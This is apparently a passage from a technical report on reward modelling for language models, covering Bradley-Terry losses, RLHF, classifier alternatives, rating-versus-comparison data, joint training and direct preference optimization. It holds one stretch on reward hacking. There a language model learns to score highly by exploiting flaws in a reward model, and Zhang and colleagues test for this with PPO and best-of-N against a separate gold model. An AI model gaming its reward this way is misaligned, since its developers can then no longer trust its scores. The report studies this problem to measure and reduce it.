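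loss = Σ ln[1 + exp(−(r(q, a⁺) − r(q, a⁻)))]

where r(q, a) is the network's score for answer a. This score replaces the inner product of features and weights. Liu and colleagues describe the usual construction: the developer takes a trained language model, removes the output layer that predicts the next word, and adds a layer that outputs a single number,

r(q, a) = ⟨φ(q, a), θ⟩

Here φ(q, a) is the list of numbers in the network's last remaining layer after it processes the question and answer. If the developer freezes the network and fits only θ, the estimation problem is the same logistic regression on feature differences as before. More often, the developer trains the whole network.

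Paul Christiano and colleagues used this loss in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and a network fitted to their choices supplied the reward for training. They assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answered at random, which is the model of mistaken labels from the previous section with α = 0.1. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the approach to train InstructGPT. They trained a language model to imitate answers written by people, fitted a reward model to raters' comparisons, and then trained the language model to earn high rewards. For the last step they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model changes in each update. The three-step procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

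### What changes with a neural network

The loss is no longer convex. For example, a tiny network might compute d, the worth of A minus the worth of B, as the product of two weights, u and v. In the running example, where raters chose A in 8 of 10 comparisons, u = v = 1.18 gives the best-fitting d of 1.39, and so does u = v = −1.18. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are zero and the loss is 6.9, compared with 5.0 at either solution. The slope there is also zero, so a point with zero slope need not be a minimum. The result of training can therefore depend on where it starts.

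The data are also much sparser than in most uses of the Bradley-Terry model. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had taken part in 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 each. In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in a single comparison. If every answer had its own worth parameter, the comparison graph would consist of isolated pairs, each with a unanimous result, so none of the gaps in worth would have a finite estimate. The reward model can therefore estimate an answer's relative worth only through the features it shares with other answers.

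Developers rarely write down a prior for the weights of a network, but two common training practices have a similar effect. The first is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, much as an L2 penalty would. The second is stopping training early. Suppose raters chose A in all ten comparisons, and the learner starts at d = 0 and takes gradient steps of size 0.1. After five steps d is 1.60, close to the MAP estimate of 1.63 under the example's normal prior. After 100 steps it is about 4.6 and still rising. The number of steps therefore acts like the width of a prior. In a large network, this implicit prior is centred on the weights the language model had before reward training.

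### How much can theory explain?

Sun and colleagues prove that the choice probabilities predicted by a suitable neural network converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows. They assume fixed features and training that gets close to the lowest possible loss. Apart from constants and logarithms, their error bound is proportional to

n^(−k/(k + N))

where N is the number of features. The constant k is larger when worth varies more smoothly with the features and when fewer choices are nearly certain. With k = 4 and four features, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. With the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, it takes about 10⁵⁸ times as many. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but it cannot explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons. Presumably the true worth has a much simpler structure than the theorem assumes.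 If it is nearly linear in the features, for example, the much faster rates from the earlier sections apply.

The error bound for a difference in worth contains the factor 1/[p(1 − p)], as in the linear case. Sun and colleagues conclude that raters should compare answers of fairly similar quality.

They then question whether developers need the Bradley-Terry model. A common way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves that choice unchanged, so only their order matters. But the sizes of the differences also matter when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If the reference gives two answers equal probability and η = 1, a difference in worth of 1 gives the better answer a probability of 73 percent after training.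 Increasing that difference to 3 preserves the order but raises the probability to 95 percent.

Their formal guarantee about order is also weak. It requires the learned order to agree with nearly all of the raters' labels, but no model can predict random mistakes. If 5 percent of labels are wrong, the theorem guarantees the right order for at most about 11 percent of pairs, which is less than guessing would achieve.

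### Replacing comparisons with wins and losses

Sun and colleagues propose using an ordinary classifier instead. They split each comparison into two training examples, labelling the chosen answer a win and the rejected one a loss. The classifier learns to predict the label from one answer at a time, and its log-odds serve as the reward. This works with any standard classifier, including decision trees, while the Bradley-Terry loss needs a model that can train on pairs.

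The classifier estimates the probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn opponent. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and each faces the other two equally often. Their probabilities of winning are then 0.81, 0.50 and 0.19. The corresponding log-odds are 1.42, 0 and −1.42, which put the answers in the right order but make the gaps between them 42 percent too large. When raters have different tastes, this method ranks answers by their Borda count, as a pooled Bradley-Terry fit does.

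Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model labeled the comparisons in place of human raters, with softmax noise that made 5 to 38 percent of the labels wrong. Each learner received 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons and then picked the best of 500 answers to each test question. The researchers evaluated the learners by scoring their chosen answers with the original reward model.

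The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry networks. At β = 1 they did better at every dataset size, and their performance fell less as labels became noisier. The Bradley-Terry networks did better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong. Because the simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the classifiers cannot have done better by describing choices more accurately. Their advantage more likely comes from how the models train on noisy data. The experiments used small models on fixed features, so the result may not hold when developers train the whole reward model.

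In the same experiments, comparing answers to different questions produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same question, in both datasets and with all three learning methods. The benefit was larger when the paired answers to the same question were closer in quality. The researchers scored ten answers per question. When they paired the two middle-scoring answers, comparisons within a question often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across questions helped substantially. When they paired the best answer with the worst, the advantage largely disappeared. Two answers drawn at random differed in score about as little as the two middle ones, which suggests that ordinary datasets contain too many near-ties.

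The simulated rater avoids the difficulty that people may have with such pairs, because it puts every answer on one scale whatever the question.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Researchers need both ratings and comparisons of the same answers to find out which kind of judgment reward models learn more from. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators saw a prompt and two answers, and rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

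Most tasks had three to five annotators. For each task, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences. They dropped the 10 percent of tasks where those three still differed widely and the 22 percent where the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) rose from 0.489 to 0.878, but discarding disagreements would raise agreement in any dataset, so the cleaned labels overstate how consistent people are.

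Annotators' preferences between two answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in the answers' helpfulness ratings. But when both answers had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases, so the comparisons contain information that the coarse ratings don't.

Wang and colleagues tested three ways to train on the comparisons. Let g be the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and let m be 1, 2 or 3 when the chosen answer was rated slightly better, better or much better, respectively.

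| Loss | Formula for one comparison |
|---|---|
| Regular Bradley-Terry | ln[1 + exp(−g)] |
| Margin | ln[1 + exp(−(g − m))] |
| Scaled | m × ln[1 + exp(−g)] |

The scaled loss treats a strong preference as if the rater had expressed it several times. If all ten comparisons in the running example had the same strength, it would give the usual estimate of 1.39. If the eight choices of A were slight preferences and the two choices of B were strong ones, they would count as 8 against 6, and the estimate would fall to 0.29. The margin loss pushes the scores apart. With m = 1 for every comparison, it would raise the estimate from 1.39 to 2.15. Neither loss is a full likelihood for the strength labels, which an ordinal model of the difference in worth would provide.

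All the reward models started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table gives their scores on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to give the better of two answers the higher score. The regression models were trained to predict ratings by least squares.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
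| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model differ by 0.3 points. A score of 93 percent on this many tasks has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference is too small to show that either format is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the labels.

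Combining the formats gave a better score than either one alone. Training on ratings first gives the second stage a better starting point, which acts as a prior mean if training is not too long. Wang and colleagues then raised the score to 94.1 by moving the weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them. They tried 28 step lengths, and if they compared them on RewardBench itself, picking the best would produce some gain by chance.

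The two kinds of model still suit different uses. The regression scores stay close to the rating scale of 0 to 4, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The final Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and are meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

### Training one network on both

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both kinds of data at once. Their network has one set of features φ and two output layers. One has weights w and gives a single score for comparisons. The other has a table of weights W and predicts several ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity. The loss is

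average of ln[1 + exp(−⟨φ(a⁺) − φ(a⁻), w⟩)] + average of ‖Wφ(a) − ratings‖²

where φ also depends on the question. This resembles the joint loss for MAP estimation, but the choices and ratings share only the features, not the weights. The ratings therefore do not fix the scale of the comparison score. The weight of a single judgment also depends on the size of its dataset instead of its noise, as with the equal-sized batches described earlier.

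Zhang and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for sharing features. The first is a bound that links the two outputs:

average predicted rating ≥ c × comparison score − ε

The theorem assumes, among other things, that ratings and comparisons broadly agree, so c is not negative. A high comparison score then guarantees at least a certain average rating. But this guarantee may be uninformative. When features are bounded, any two linear scores satisfy such an inequality if ε is large enough, and the theorem does not show that ε is small.

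The second argument is that training the two outputs together makes both more accurate in large samples than training them separately, because both datasets provide information about the shared features. This is plausible when one set of features suits both tasks. If the ratings and comparisons reflect different qualities, sharing features could make one of the outputs worse.

In the experiments, joint training helped the ratings output most. The table shows its average score on two benchmarks, before and after adding comparisons.

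| Network, comparisons and ratings | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback | 50.6 → 63.6 | 50.2 → 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 | 55.8 → 65.4 | 51.8 → 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback | 76.3 → 80.7 | 57.2 → 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 | 66.0 → 79.9 | 52.0 → 64.4 |

These gains include the effect of having more data. The comparison output also improved. On RewardBench with Gemma 2B, it scored 72.8 with the larger dataset and 71.0 with the smaller one, compared with 68.2 and 64.2 for plain Bradley-Terry training. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 and a 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.8, which is effectively a tie, although they report that the smaller model outperforms the larger one.

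They mainly study reward hacking, in which a language model learns to score highly by exploiting flaws in the reward model. To test for it, they trained language models against each reward model with PPO and also used best-of-N sampling with up to 405 answers. They scored the results with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. The out-of-distribution tests used prompts from a different dataset than the one used to train the reward models.

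In these tests with Gemma 2B, an earlier method that adds a text-generation objective to reward training improved the gold score under PPO but lowered it as best-of-N selection became stronger. Another method, which separates quality from length, showed the reverse pattern. Averaging the scores of separately trained comparison and rating models worked under PPO but did worse than plain Bradley-Terry in best-of-N. The jointly trained model had the highest gold scores in both tests, even when the researchers used only its comparison output. With Mistral 7B, plain Bradley-Terry training showed no clear reward hacking, but joint training still did better.

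The gold model was trained on the dataset that supplied the test prompts. The results therefore show that joint training transfers better to another dataset's preferences as the gold model represents them. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a test with people.

### Direct preference optimization

A developer can also skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. It relies on the formula given earlier for the best policy when there is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀:

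π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(η × worth of a)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

worth of a = (1/η) × ln[π(a) / π₀(a)] + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels in a comparison. The Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−h/η)), with h = ln[π(A) / π₀(A)] − ln[π(B) / π₀(B)]

The developer adjusts the language model π to maximise this likelihood on the recorded comparisons. The language model then acts as its own reward model, and an answer's implied worth is how much more probable training has made it. Papers on DPO usually write β for 1/η, and this β is not the inverse temperature.

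In the running example, the best-fitting d is ln 4. If the reference gives A and B equal probability and η = 1, the fitted policy gives A four times the probability of B. With η = 2, the ratio is 16.

The result also depends on the reference. If only these two answers are possible and the reference gives A 10 percent, the fitted policy gives A 31 percent, although raters prefer it. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives in such cases, and that DPO can settle on a policy that favours the answer people like less. DPO can do this, but the paper's own formulas give RLHF with the same penalty the same optimum of 31 percent, so the problem comes from the penalty rather than the step from RLHF to DPO. The paper proposes adding a constraint that makes the policy favour the preferred answer, and reports state-of-the-art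 results on standard benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues compared DPO with methods that use an explicit reward model. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the HelpSteer2-Preference data using DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers on three benchmarks.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
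| DPO with the scaled loss | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the reinforcement learning methods' lead to online training, in which the language model keeps generating new answers and the reward model scores them. But the reward model had also learned from the ratings, while DPO used only the comparisons. The gap between PPO and REINFORCE is also larger than the gap between DPO and PPO on all three benchmarks, so the choice of algorithm matters at least as much as having a reward model.

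### Many policies with the same loss

DPO inherits another problem from the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* that the DPO loss can have many minimisers, only one of which is the best policy under the penalty. This can happen because a language model can write an unlimited number of answers and the comparisons link only a few of them.

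Suppose there is a third answer, C, that nobody compared with A or B, and the reference gives each answer one third. With η = 1, the ten comparisons determine only that A should be four times as probable as B. All of these policies have the same loss:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Under the third policy, the answer that raters preferred is much less likely than it was at the start. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves that when the data leave out some answers, DPO has solutions that give the compared answers arbitrarily small probabilities. If the sampling covers every answer and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the solution is unique.

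Which minimiser the developer gets depends on training. If each answer had its own adjustable score, gradient descent from the reference would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged, leading to the second policy. In a real language model the answers share weights, so training can also raise or lower C's score.

Comparisons of A and B do not determine the value of C for an ordinary reward model either. But RLHF, unlike standard DPO, samples new answers from the language model during training. If the language model starts to produce C more often, the reward model scores C and the developer can ask raters about it.

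Hong and colleagues address the problem with a softmax over more than two options. For each question, they compare the chosen answer with the rejected one and with answers to other questions in the same batch. These extra comparisons need no labels, because an answer to a different question is almost certainly worse. They provide the missing information that irrelevant answers have low worth. In an initial experiment, a model trained with DPO had not learned this. The implied worth of mismatched answers was not much lower than that of ordinary rejected ones.

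In tests with a Mistral 7B model, the new loss raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 17.4 to 19.2 percent, and the MT-Bench score from 7.55 to 7.71. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, and this difference could be due to chance. The gain was larger with several answers per question, where the new loss reached 22.0 percent, compared with 16.0 percent for a version of DPO based on the Plackett-Luce model. However, adding a fixed margin to ordinary DPO gave 22.3 percent, and adding the same margin to the new loss gave 23.0 percent. The theoretical flaw is real, but simple adjustments to DPO seem to recover most of the practical benefit. The new loss also needs more memory and computation.

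### Reward models in 2026

Bradley-Terry reward models now have several competitors. *RightDiff* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) sort them into three families:

- Scalar reward models give each answer one number. Most of the models described above belong here.
- Prompted judges are general language models that a developer asks to compare two answers, without special training.
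- Generative reward models learn to write out an assessment before they decide. Some of them follow an explicit list of criteria, called a rubric.

Both papers use scalar models as baselines and as one of several sources of preferences for training a 7-billion-parameter language model. Scalar models therefore remain part of current research, although most of those named as baselines date from 2024. The two papers share much of their experimental design, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence. Neither paper measures how widely commercial developers use each family.

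*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences between legal answers, likewise tests scalar models beside general and specially trained generative ones. The researchers show each pair to a generative model in both orders, because such models can favour an answer for its position. Scalar models avoid this bias because they score each answer separately. They are also fast. Wang and colleagues estimate that a score takes about as much computation as generating one word fragment, while a written assessment can require generating hundreds.

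Researchers also still use DPO widely. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls DPO's objective the "foundation for modern preference alignment methods", though that paper proposes a new variant of DPO and is not a survey of practice.

For some tasks, developers can replace the preference model with verifiable rewards, which Liu and colleagues include among the recent extensions of RLHF. These rewards come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the known result. In this report's terms, a verifiable reward is a numerical reward with very little noise, but it measures only what can be checked automatically. It can't be used to judge which of two correct explanations is clearer, so it complements comparisons more than it replaces them.

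Benchmark scores give only a rough idea of how well scalar models do. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues' model ranked first of more than 140 on RewardBench with a score of 94.1, just ahead of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 93.8. *AdaJudge* (2026) still describes the Skywork model, which was trained on 80,000 comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, as the leader. High scores on RewardBench also don't guarantee high scores on other benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the jointly trained Mistral models scored about 80 on RewardBench but only 63 to 64 on RM-Bench.

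Part of RewardBench also measures agreement with GPT-4, because some of the correct answers in its category of difficult chat questions come from GPT-4 and others from people. Wang and colleagues' model trailed Skywork's by at most 2.2 points on the subsets that people labelled, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those that GPT-4 labelled. Wang and colleagues suggest that Skywork's model had learned GPT-4's preferences from training data that included GPT-4's judgments.
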